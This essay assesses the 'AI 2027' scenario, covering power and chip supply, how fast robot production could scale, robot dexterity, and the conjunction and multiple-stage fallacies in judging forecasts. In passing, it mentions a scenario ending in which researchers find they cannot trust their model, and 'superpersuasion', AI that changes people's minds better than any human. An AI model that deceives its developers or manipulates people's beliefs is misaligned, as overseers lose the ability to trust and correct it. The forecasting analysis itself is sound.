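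That is growth of roughly 60 percent a year. Dean's rate of 2.25 times a year, continued for five years, would give 58 times as much compute, and Epoch AI's 3.3 times would give nearly 400. A larger share and better chips therefore close only part of the gap, and if the IEA is right, compute growth has to slow sharply before 2030. The AI Futures Project's 2025 estimate for 2030, which Europe 2031 gives as 435 GW, looks far too high compared with the IEA's projection. Running continuously, that much hardware would use about 3,800 TWh a year, nearly four times what the IEA projects for all data centres.

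The method is imprecise, though. The IEA found that AI-focused data centres used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than the year before. With chips about 1.3 times as efficient, compute should only have doubled, but Epoch AI's trend shows much faster growth. This may be partly because Epoch AI counts chips sold, including those with no data centre to house them yet. The newest chips' efficiency may also be improving faster than the IEA's long-run average.

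The more important date for *AI 2027* is the end of 2027, when Dean projects that AI will use about 60 GW worldwide. On the IEA's path, all data centres would draw an average of about 60 GW at the start of 2026 and 80 GW two years later. If AI took the entire 20 GW increase, and each new H100-equivalent needed the 550 watts Dean assumes, the world would have about 51 million H100-equivalents instead of 100 million. It could have somewhat more if the chips didn't always run at full power, and fewer if other uses of data centres also grew.

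Demand grew by 17 percent in 2025, in line with the IEA's projection. But the agency's projected path is hard to reconcile with what the leading developers are building. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, which means adding about 7 GW between them in a year. On the IEA's path, demand worldwide rises by about 9 GW in that year. Either the path is too low, or the two companies are taking most of the new supply. The second possibility would be enough for the scenario, because it has a single company doing the decisive research.

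A country can also have enough power stations but be unable to deliver their output to the places where data centres are built. Dean estimated that AI would use 50 GW in the United States by the end of 2027, only about 3.5 percent of the country's generating capacity. But developers tend to build in the same few areas. The Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reports in *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026) that in some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would need more electricity than the present peak demand. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, puts the planned capacity of just 93 large "AI factories" at around 50 GW, comparable to the demand of Great Britain.

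### Whether money or equipment runs out first

Money does not seem to be the main limit now. According to the IEA, five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the agency expects that to rise 75 percent to about $700 billion in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* reports that Bank of America puts global data centre spending at $1 trillion in 2026.

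Dean forecast $600 billion of spending on AI data centres in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. The newer totals include some ordinary computing, so the comparison is rough, but spending appears to be at or above forecast, while the stock of chips was slightly below forecast. We would expect this if equipment were scarce, because buyers would bid up its price.

Gas turbine orders also suggest that developers are short of equipment rather than money. Lightwave's *AI drives data center power investment surge says International Energy Agency* reports that makers of advanced gas turbines have sold out years ahead, because few foundries can produce the alloys and single-crystal blades for the hottest parts. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025.

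But money could become the limit later. The IEA says data centres now cost more than technology companies can pay from their own resources, so construction depends on investors' confidence. Forecasters already disagree about how long the boom will last. The IEA expects about $4 trillion of investment by 2030, an average of $800 billion a year from 2026, whereas Bank of America expects annual spending to reach $2.1 trillion by 2028. Manufacturers share these doubts, and *The IEA Weighs in* describes them as cautious about building new factories. Their caution prolongs the physical shortage, because a turbine maker that expects the boom to end in 2029 has little reason to open a plant in 2030.

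### Ways around the shortage

Developers who cannot wait for a grid connection can generate electricity on site. They have proposed 70 GW of on-site capacity, nearly all in the United States, but only 5.6 GW is under construction. The IEA expects between 15 and 27 GW of on-site gas power by 2030. Because the load varies and the site has no other power stations to fall back on, a 1 GW data centre needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators. The IEA doubts that on-site generation is faster than a grid connection at scale, given the shortage of turbines, although a company that ordered its turbines early can still gain years on its rivals.

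Grid operators could help more quickly by changing the terms of connection. The IEA suggests connecting data centres sooner if they agree to use less power when supplies are tight. Batteries would make this easier, and the agency thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030.

Better algorithms get more out of chips that are already running. The IEA estimates that software and hardware improvements together have recently cut the energy needed for a given AI task at least tenfold a year, far faster than anyone can build power stations. But people keep giving AI harder tasks. Work by agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer, and a thousandfold increase cancels three years of tenfold savings. Efficiency gains therefore help most with running today's models cheaply.

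The decisive research in a rapid-automation scenario may not need many new chips, which is the most important reply to the objection that chip supply can't keep pace. Dean expected the leading company to have 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. It would use 6 percent of them to run a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed, and another 35 percent for the copies' experiments. Together, these would take 6 to 8 million H100-equivalents.

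A leading company may have that much by the end of 2026. OpenBrain's 2 GW in late 2025 corresponded to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and OpenAI had almost the same power. Fourfold growth in 2026 would give OpenAI about 10 million. Using most of them for research would leave few for training new models or serving customers. The 6 percent figure also assumes that algorithms have improved as quickly as the scenario describes. With less efficient models, the same chips would run far fewer AI researchers.

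If those assumptions hold, a shortage of memory or turbines in 2028 would come too late to stop an acceleration that finished in 2027, though it could still slow one that lasted several years.

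## Estimating how fast robots and factories could be built

Even if a company reached superintelligence on chips it already had, it would need a great many new robots and factories to rebuild the physical economy. The two endings of *AI 2027* have different dates for when production reaches a million new robots a month. In the darker ending, the American and Chinese special economic zones reach that rate by the end of 2028. In the other ending, it is projected in February 2028 to happen by the middle of that year.

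In *AI 2027*, the build-up starts with car factories. The United States makes about a million cars a month, so by the scenario's estimate, converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain, by then worth $10 trillion, can buy the factories with a fraction of a percent of its shares. People who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for high pay, and AI tells them through phones and smart glasses how to build the factories. Scott Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten that some of the first zones might cover only a few blocks of Detroit.

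The scenario bases its estimate on the Second World War, when American car makers switched to making planes and tanks. Kokotajlo and his co-authors assume that superintelligence would manage the conversion about five times faster, which they call a reasonable but very uncertain guess. Alexander cites Willow Run, a bomber factory that was producing a bomber an hour three years after the government asked Ford to build it. Ford had almost unlimited money and government support, and could draw on its existing plants and staff. Alexander describes the scenario as doing in one year what 1940s officials did in three, which is a threefold speed-up rather than fivefold, and he is sceptical even of that.

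### What counts as a robot

A million robots a month is 12 million a year. For Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated how many robots the world made in 2025 and how fast production had grown since 2022:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
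| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If the scenario's robots were all humanoids, 12 million a year would be 750 times the 2025 output. Reaching that would take 9.6 doublings, or nearly five years at the current rate. On the same trend, output would be about a million humanoids a year by mid-2028, a twelfth of what the scenario projects.

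But the scenario's million robots a month include driverless vehicles and specialised assembly equipment as well as humanoids, and *AI 2027* says in a footnote that many of the new robots are machine tools that cannot move around. The world made about 667,000 humanoids, quadrupeds and arms in 2025. Reaching 12 million a year would take an 18-fold increase, or just over four doublings, although output of arms, which make up most of the total, is growing slowly. Driverless vehicles could make the target easier still, because existing American factories would produce a million robots a month if every new car they made could drive itself.

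The 750-fold gap is therefore the largest fair estimate. The essay *Toward deep automation* makes the related point that machines could build more machines without large numbers of humanoid robots. The scenario depends more on whether the new machines can build factories than on how many of them are humanoid.

Denain and Rivière also distrust the six-month doubling time. Growing from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than growing from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far want humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots cannot do much useful work. The quadruped trend is more reliable, since customers use those robots for inspection and security. Chinese manufacturers have cut quadruped prices by more than 90 percent relative to those of the American company Boston Dynamics, and the cheapest quadrupeds now cost about $1,600.

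### How fast production grew in wartime

A robot that could do most manual work would cause a sudden jump in demand for robots. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gives an example in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). A $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of working around the clock. Even at a quarter of human speed, it would pay for itself in about six months, ignoring repair and computing costs.

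Denain and Rivière estimated how manufacturers would respond to such a jump by looking at earlier shocks. In the table, a growth factor of 2 means output doubled every year. The last column shows the later growth factor divided by the earlier one.

| Product | Growth factor before | Growth factor after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
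| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière use an acceleration of 1.4 to 2.2, which leaves out the fastest and slowest cases. They then suppose that the shock comes at the end of 2027, when they expect humanoid output to be about 200,000 a year and doubling every nine months. At that rate, output grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, which the acceleration raises to between 3.5 and 5.5. Three years after the shock, output would be roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year.

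The scenario requires much faster growth than that. In the slower of its two endings, production rises from 200,000 to 12 million humanoids a year within 2028, a 60-fold increase. Nothing in the table grew even fivefold in a year. At 5.5-fold growth a year, a 60-fold increase would take about two years and five months.

The wartime cases could overstate or understate how fast robot production could grow. A government at war can order a car maker to build tanks, but a robot company could not order other firms to build robots. However, robots that replaced much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more than any product in the table, so investors would have stronger reasons to remove obstacles.

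### Factories and gearboxes

Historical growth rates don't show what would run short, so Denain and Rivière also worked through what it takes to make a robot, starting with a new factory. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and they think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant is faster, taking six to ten months in the United States.

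If OpenBrain bought its car factories in February 2028 and converted them at that pace, the factories would start making robots between August and December. The zones could waive permits, which might bring American construction closer to China's speed. But even at China's speed, plants begun that February could not produce a million robots a month by mid-2028.

The scenario's assumption that a car plant could make about as many robots as cars looks reasonable. Car factories produce about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, and Denain and Rivière estimate that humanoid factories could produce 0.09 robots. They based this on RoboFab, a plant run by the American company Agility, assuming that it reaches 60 percent of its target of 10,000 robots a year. RoboFab currently makes at most 500 a year, so the estimate depends on at least a twelvefold increase. Labour should not be a serious obstacle.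 Building enough plants to make 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take between 40,000 and 120,000.

Parts are a tighter limit, especially the precision gearboxes called reducers, which trade a motor's speed for turning force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. In the basic design that Denain and Rivière costed, six are planetary reducers, which suit joints that carry weight, such as those in the thighs. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids, and the supply of another type of reducer sets the same limit. Even reaching that number would require humanoid makers to buy the entire supply of both types. Torque sensors and precise position sensors would run short at about 1.25 million humanoids a year, while cameras and batteries are plentiful.

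To make 12 million humanoids a year, manufacturers would need 24 times as many planetary reducers as they produce now. This may be possible, because reducers need tolerances of micrometres rather than the nanometres of computer chips, and suppliers can make them without clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on present plans, and think demand for useful robots could raise it 10- to 30-fold by 2030. The number of reducers needed depends heavily on the design of the hand. Tesla's current humanoid, Optimus, has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied it, each robot might need three times as many reducers. Simple grippers would avoid this increase.

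Putting factories and parts together, Denain and Rivière estimate what the world could be making by the end of 2030 after a shock at the end of 2027:

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million a year | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million a year | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million a year | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

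The humanoid figures are lower than those from the wartime comparison because much of 2028 would be spent building production capacity rather than robots. If we count only humanoids, even the plausible range is still below the scenario's rate two years after the scenario reaches it.

During the war in Ukraine, production of small piloted drones began in artisan workshops and rose to more than 2 million a year without large factories. In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon gets priority for the new robots, many of which are drones and missiles. The scenario's military build-up could therefore be much faster than its civilian growth.

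Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* is more optimistic, calculating that converted car factories might be producing a billion robots a year in under five years. Todd compared robots with cars by weight, but readers objected that a robot has far more motors and joints per kilogram, the same problem Denain and Rivière found when they counted reducers. Todd also mentions a suggestion that a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's current lithium production. One commenter defended the figure by suggesting output could grow tenfold every year, but Todd replied that wartime production never kept that up for five years. The estimate is best read as showing that the world has enough heavy industry to make a very large number of robots eventually.

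### Whether superintelligence could go five times faster

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly set aside robots that help to build more robots. The scenario relies most on superintelligence and on such robots, so under its assumptions their figures are a baseline that superintelligence should beat.

The assumed fivefold speed-up is almost exactly what the scenario's robot dates require. At the accelerated growth factors of 3.5 to 5.5, going from 200,000 to 12 million humanoids a year takes 2.4 to 3.3 years, which a fivefold speed-up cuts to six to eight months. Starting in February 2028, the zones would reach a million humanoids a month between August and October, later than in one of the scenario's endings and earlier than in the other. Whether the robot dates are plausible therefore depends mostly on whether the fivefold figure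 is.

In *AI 2027*, the speed-up comes from AI that talks to every supplier at once, tracks every shipment, and watches each worker through a camera to explain which piece goes where. It also cites Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who said Elon Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the usual time, though it doesn't take his remark at face value.

Better coordination could eliminate much of the time crews spend waiting for a part to arrive or for an engineer to find a fault. But a gear-cutting machine can cut only so many gears in an hour, and raising output beyond that limit requires building more machines. If a conversion takes ten months, and better management could eliminate everything except three months of machine work, the conversion would be about three times faster, close to Alexander's version of the claim. A fivefold speedup would require eliminating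 four-fifths of the time. Nobody has measured what share of the time management could eliminate in a robot factory, and it probably differs between assembling robots and making their gearboxes.

The AI Futures Project thinks industry can overcome its extra barriers when AI can help with both the engineering and the bureaucracy. This is a persuasive argument that the conversion would happen, but it is less persuasive on whether the conversion would take five months or three years.

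### Machines that build machines

Once robots can do all the work in factories, mines and power stations, industry can grow without hiring anyone. *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay by Forethought researchers Davidson and Hadshar, makes this argument in detail. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discuss the argument and divide the process into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce themselves without people, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom.

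The gains in the first phase depend on how much expert instructions would improve an average worker's performance. David Manheim objected that Davidson and Hadshar assume workers' abilities follow a bell curve. If the best workers are instead many times better than the average, AI that brought everyone up to their level would raise output much more than a bell curve implies. That is true of planning and finding faults, where an instruction can replace experience, but less true of welding, where a novice told exactly what to do would still lack manual practice.

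For the second phase, *AI 2027* uses car factories to make a rough estimate of how long a fully robotic economy would take to double. A modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, so such an economy might reproduce itself in about the same time. But a car factory mostly assembles what others have made. Its output also depends on steelworks, mines and chip plants, which robots would have to double too.

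Binder deals with that problem by using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The entry for aluminium, for instance, covers the electricity, ore and machining that go into it. Other tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. Binder adds the robots and chips needed to replace the workers, then uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together.

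As a simplified example, suppose a group of industries owns $100 billion of machines and buildings. In a year, after paying for materials and energy, they produce $120 billion of new machines and buildings, while $20 billion of the old ones wear out. If they keep everything they make, they finish the year with $200 billion, double what they started with. Today they could not use the extra machines, because there would be no one to operate them.

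Binder finds that a fully automated economy using the production methods of 2017 could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Robots and chips are such a small part of the total that making them ten times more expensive hardly changes the result. If people consumed half the output, doubling would take 20 months. If the economy ran on solar, batteries and nuclear power instead of fossil fuels, it would take closer to two years. Mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output, so more expensive ores would not slow growth much.

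Binder also replies to the objection that some tasks will always need people. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from all the other tasks could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes that displaced workers can move freely, which is the favourable case of the weak-link argument.

These results support rapid growth in the 2030s more than they support the scenario's timeline for 2028. An economy that doubles every year is growing very fast by historical standards, but humanoid output is already doubling every six months. Self-reproduction cannot account for the first million robots a month, because the robots that would build them do not exist yet. *AI 2027* acknowledges this by having the zones buy heavily from the human economy at first, which lets them double in less than the year they would need on their own.

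Binder's model of the transition is slower than the scenario. If AGI arrived today, investors would compete for machine tools and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods would rise at first. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years, and total economic output would take several years to double. The robot figure is close to the 10 to 30 million a year that Denain and Rivière got from wartime growth rates, though Binder used a completely different method. Both results suggest that the scenario's robot numbers are roughly two years too early, unless superintelligence speeds up the work.

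After the transition, the doubling time matters far more than the starting point. Going from 10 million robots a year to a billion takes 6.6 doublings. That is nearly seven years if industry doubles annually and less than seven weeks if it doubles weekly, a rate Davidson and MacAskill discuss. The main evidence that such speeds are possible is that some plants and insects multiply within weeks. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* argued that biology should not be treated as a maximum, just as a cheetah's pace does not limit a machine's speed. But a plant builds itself from air, water and a few minerals at room temperature, without steelworks or chip factories, so its growth is evidence that fast reproduction is possible, but not that anything resembling today's industry could do it.

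Repairs could also slow the loop. A commenter on Todd's estimate pointed out that a car driven 20 hours a day for three years would cover about a million miles and probably need two new engines and three new transmissions. Robots working around the clock might likewise need many replacement gearboxes, leaving fewer for new robots.

People who have thought hard about whether industry could ever run without humans still disagree. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra argues that AI able to maintain its own factories, mines and robots is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never arrive.

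Where industry grows first may also matter. China builds factories two or three times faster than most Western countries, and its robot makers, suppliers and customers often share the same industrial districts. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether an authoritarian state could fail to reach AGI first and still come out ahead in industry. Binder notes that with a one-year doubling time, a two-year head start means four times the production.

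### Whether robots can learn to use their hands

All of these estimates assume that the robots are good enough to be worth making. Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), argues that they are not close. Rodney Brooks has spent decades building robots, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. (Brooks's current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money.)

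The objection is mainly about touch. Figure and Tesla, two of the leading humanoid companies, plan to train their robots on videos of people using their hands. Brooks accepts that learning from huge amounts of data worked for speech, images and text. But engineers already had good ways to record those signals and prepare them for learning, because people had long since found ways to store and transmit them. No one has an equivalent technology for touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 in each fingertip, and video doesn't record the signals from these receptors.

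Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. The result supports Brooks's view that touch matters, but she did light the match. A robot four times slower than a person could produce about as much in a 168-hour week as the person does in 40 hours. Brooks replies to a similar point that robots trained by present methods won't learn such tasks at all, so speed is not the problem. The woman could also rely on feeling in the rest of her hand and a lifetime of practice.

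Binder thinks the obstacle has been control rather than hardware. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook that has no sense of touch, and people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. If a person can do skilled work through a crude machine, an AI with the same understanding should be able to do it too. Factories could also redesign their products and tools so that assembly needed less dexterity. This reply is strong for factory work, where engineers control the surroundings, but weaker for repairing an old building, where the robot has to cope with whatever is behind the wall.

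By August 2026, according to Binder, robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, but this does not settle the argument. Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes, had already explained that folding is a poor test because a robot can fold a towel by opening and closing its hand, with a precision of one to three centimetres and no sense of touch. Holson proposed harder tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt that has one sleeve inside out and fastening a button. Success at a wide range of such tasks would be much better evidence against Brooks.

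Humanoid hardware is getting cheaper. China's Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell Optimus for $20,000. If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, manufacturers would build about 64,000 in 2026. That would show that they can expand production, but sales to laboratories and marketing departments are little evidence of whether the robots can replace workers. Scientific American reports that most humanoids are still learning in simulators or under the control of human operators. It contrasts Brooks's forecast with that of Huang, who in March 2025 called useful humanoids a "few-years-away problem".

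Brooks also warns that full-sized walking robots are dangerous. They stay upright by pumping energy into their legs, and when they fall, the legs can hit anything nearby with great force. A robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass and needs about eight times the energy, so the safety of today's small models is a poor guide to the safety of full-sized ones. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away. This would keep humanoids out of homes and hospitals for some time, but it would matter less in a factory without people. It could be a nuisance during the scenario's conversion phase, when thousands of human workers share the floor with the first robots.

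In *AI 2027*, superintelligence solves the dexterity problem between February and May 2028 by designing better robots and training them largely in simulation. Brooks's ten-year forecast assumes human researchers, so it does not directly contradict the scenario. But a robot can learn in simulation to feel a match slipping only if someone has measured how slipping feels, which requires physical sensors and real objects. Superintelligence would probably need far fewer measurements than people do, but it would still have to build the sensors, test them and fit them to robots before the car plants could start making working hands. Robots with wheels and grippers could avoid much of this delay, and Brooks expects many of them to be at work within fifteen years and to be called humanoids.

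## Judging a forecast made of many steps

A reader could find every step of *AI 2027* possible, from superhuman coders to robots with working hands, and still doubt that they will all happen. The conjunction rule of probability supports that doubt. Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is on its own:

*P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)*

The last term is the chance of B once A has happened, and it can't exceed 1, so adding a detail to a story can lower its probability but never raise it. If a superhuman coder has a 20 percent chance of arriving in March 2027, any story in which one arrives that month has at most a 20 percent chance of coming true.

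### Why detail makes a story seem likelier

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge the opposite. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice, to 142 students, and 85 percent thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Some might have taken "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman added "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" for a new group, but 57 percent still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. In another version, 36 percent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the same mistake.

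Professional forecasters have also judged two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some participants how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the break alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and the break, although both can't happen unless the break does. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people more naturally judge how likely a break would be after an invasion, and that this higher probability raises their estimate for both events together.

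In *AI 2027*, China steals an American model, which gives both governments a reason to hurry. Readers could make the same mistake here and judge an arms race that begins with a theft to be more likely than one that begins for any reason at all. The experiments show that people tend to overestimate the probability of stories like this, but they don't measure how unlikely any particular story is.

### Marcus's eight lottery tickets

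In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the scenario "a house of improbable longshots" and uses the Linda experiment to argue against it. He supposes that the scenario needs eight things to happen, gives each a 5 percent chance and treats them as independent "for simplicity". Multiplied together, these give the scenario about 4 chances in 100 billion.

The answer depends almost entirely on the 5 percent, which Marcus calls generous but doesn't derive from evidence about each step. With eight independent steps at 50 percent each, the combined chance is 0.4 percent. At 80 percent each it is 17 percent, and at 95 percent it is 66 percent. His final figure is also for the whole darker ending, in which bioengineered, human-like creatures have replaced people by 2035, so it can be used to infer very little about the chance of superintelligence.

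Marcus's argument about timing is stronger. The scenario needs AI that is very good at helping with AI research by the end of 2025, which he thought unlikely, and a delay in that step would delay every later one. But delays add up rather than multiplying as probabilities do, so if one step comes a year late, the later steps come a year late and the outcome can still happen. METR found that AI had probably caused most of a near-doubling in Anthropic's pace of improvement, which suggests that the step Marcus doubted happened within about a year of the scenario's date.

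### Ten steps to 0.4 percent

A more careful version of the argument came from a 2023 essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, estimated the chance of ten steps, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded:

| Step, by 2043 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
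|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
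| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | 0.40% |

They define transformative AGI as AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is already in use on a large scale. A superhuman AI that was too expensive for ordinary work wouldn't count. Their estimate therefore applies mainly to the last step in the rapid scenarios, rebuilding the economy. An AI company could reach superintelligence in its own data centre without cheap robots, and perhaps while paying far more than $25 an hour.

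Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a method which multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Their ten estimates have a geometric mean of about 58 percent. Raising that mean to 79 percent would raise the final answer from 0.4 percent to 10 percent. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10 and 45 percent, and reaching the top of that range would take a mean of 92 percent.

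They say their answer would be too low if they had overlooked other routes to the same outcome or used ordinary probabilities where the method needs conditional ones. They believe they avoided both mistakes. For example, they assume that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's world does.

The third and fifth steps both depend on how much computing power an AGI needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are so unsure of this that their central range covers eight orders of magnitude. If running costs do fall below $25 an hour, the AI probably needs relatively little computing power, so the world also needs fewer chips. The 46 percent estimate for the fifth step may not allow enough for that. The third step matters most to the result, but raising it from 16 to 80 percent would raise the final estimate only to 2 percent, still well below the judges'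 range.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2016 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named a misuse of this method the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone splits an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a misleadingly small number.

His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists them, from the "Free-for-all" through Iowa and New Hampshire to the "Endgame". Silver gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance at each stage, or about 2 percent overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four of the six. At 50 percent for each of the remaining two, his chance would have been 25 percent, but prediction markets had him at 74 percent, and he won the nomination.

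Yudkowsky identifies three faults in this kind of reasoning. The first is failing to use conditional probabilities. A candidate who has won the early contests is probably stronger than he looked in August, so forecasters should give him a higher chance at the next stage. Yudkowsky thinks people get this wrong even when they know the rule, because imagining a surprise changes their minds much less than experiencing one.

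The second fault is to treat a stage as necessary when the event could happen without it, though Yudkowsky doesn't think this mattered much in Silver's case. The third is that people avoid extreme probabilities. The markets' 74 percent implied something like 90 percent for one remaining stage and 80 percent for the other, figures that would have sounded overconfident from a pundit. If nobody will give any stage more than 80 percent, a sceptic can make any event look improbable by adding stages.

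Silver later conceded that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. But the multiplication may not have been the main problem. *Thoughts on Faulty Priors*, an article on a Princeton election site, attributes the error to analysts' commitment to a theory that party insiders choose the nominee, and says this made them slow to believe the polls. Later in the campaign Silver put Trump's odds at considerably less than 20 percent, so his overall estimate of Trump's chances was also too low. This is also only one case, and events with a 2 percent chance do sometimes happen.

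Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities throughout. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, he adds that he wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the estimate had been high enough. He defends the method, arguing that thinking through the steps protects people from the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long things take and how much can go wrong. In the comments on one of Kaufman's Facebook posts, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

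A forecast can reasonably be split into steps, provided that each estimate is conditional on the earlier steps. Yudkowsky himself had earlier warned of the opposite mistake in *Conjunction Fallacy*, which asked readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

### When one success makes the next likelier

The conditional estimates matter a lot. Suppose a scenario has five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

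Now suppose that the steps depend on something nobody knows yet, such as whether AI can learn unfamiliar work as readily as people do. There is a 70 percent chance that it can, in which case each step has a 95 percent chance. There is a 30 percent chance that it can't, and then each step has only a 45 percent chance. Each step still has an 80 percent chance overall, because 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.8. But the chance of all five is now

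*0.7 × 0.95⁵ + 0.3 × 0.45⁵ = 0.55*

The answer rises from 33 to 55 percent because each success is evidence that AI can learn this way. The first step has an 80 percent chance. If it succeeds, the second has an 87 percent chance, and with each further success the chances for the remaining steps rise to 91, 93 and 94 percent. Multiplying the five figures gives 55 percent. A forecaster who used 80 percent for all five steps would get 33 percent and make Yudkowsky's first mistake.

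Success at one step can also make a later one less likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect AGI to make strict regulation much more likely and to raise the risk of war, because a country that sees its rivals pulling ahead may attack. *AI 2027* allows for something similar in the ending where OpenBrain slows down after its researchers find they can't trust their model. A reader who raises the odds of better AI because coding has gone well should consider lowering the odds that governments will leave AI companies alone.

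### The exact story and its main outcome

Kokotajlo told a Lawfare podcast that he expects the real future to differ from *AI 2027* in many ways. The chance that everything happens as written is close to zero. The useful figure is the chance of the main outcome, such as superintelligence by a certain year, because the world could reach that outcome by other routes.

Some of the story's striking details make little difference to that figure. Astral Codex Ten describes a debate among the scenario's writers over whether to include superpersuasion, AI that is better than any human at changing people's minds. They thought it weakly probable and included it, but Scott Alexander says the scenario would change little without it. Showing that superpersuasion won't happen would therefore rule out the exact story but give little reason to doubt the broader forecast.

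Other routes to the same outcome add to its probability. If the five-step path in the example has a 55 percent chance, and another path would lead to the same outcome in a fifth of the cases where the first fails, the total is 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.2, or 64 percent. For *AI 2027*, another path might be a different company or a training method that nobody has thought of yet.

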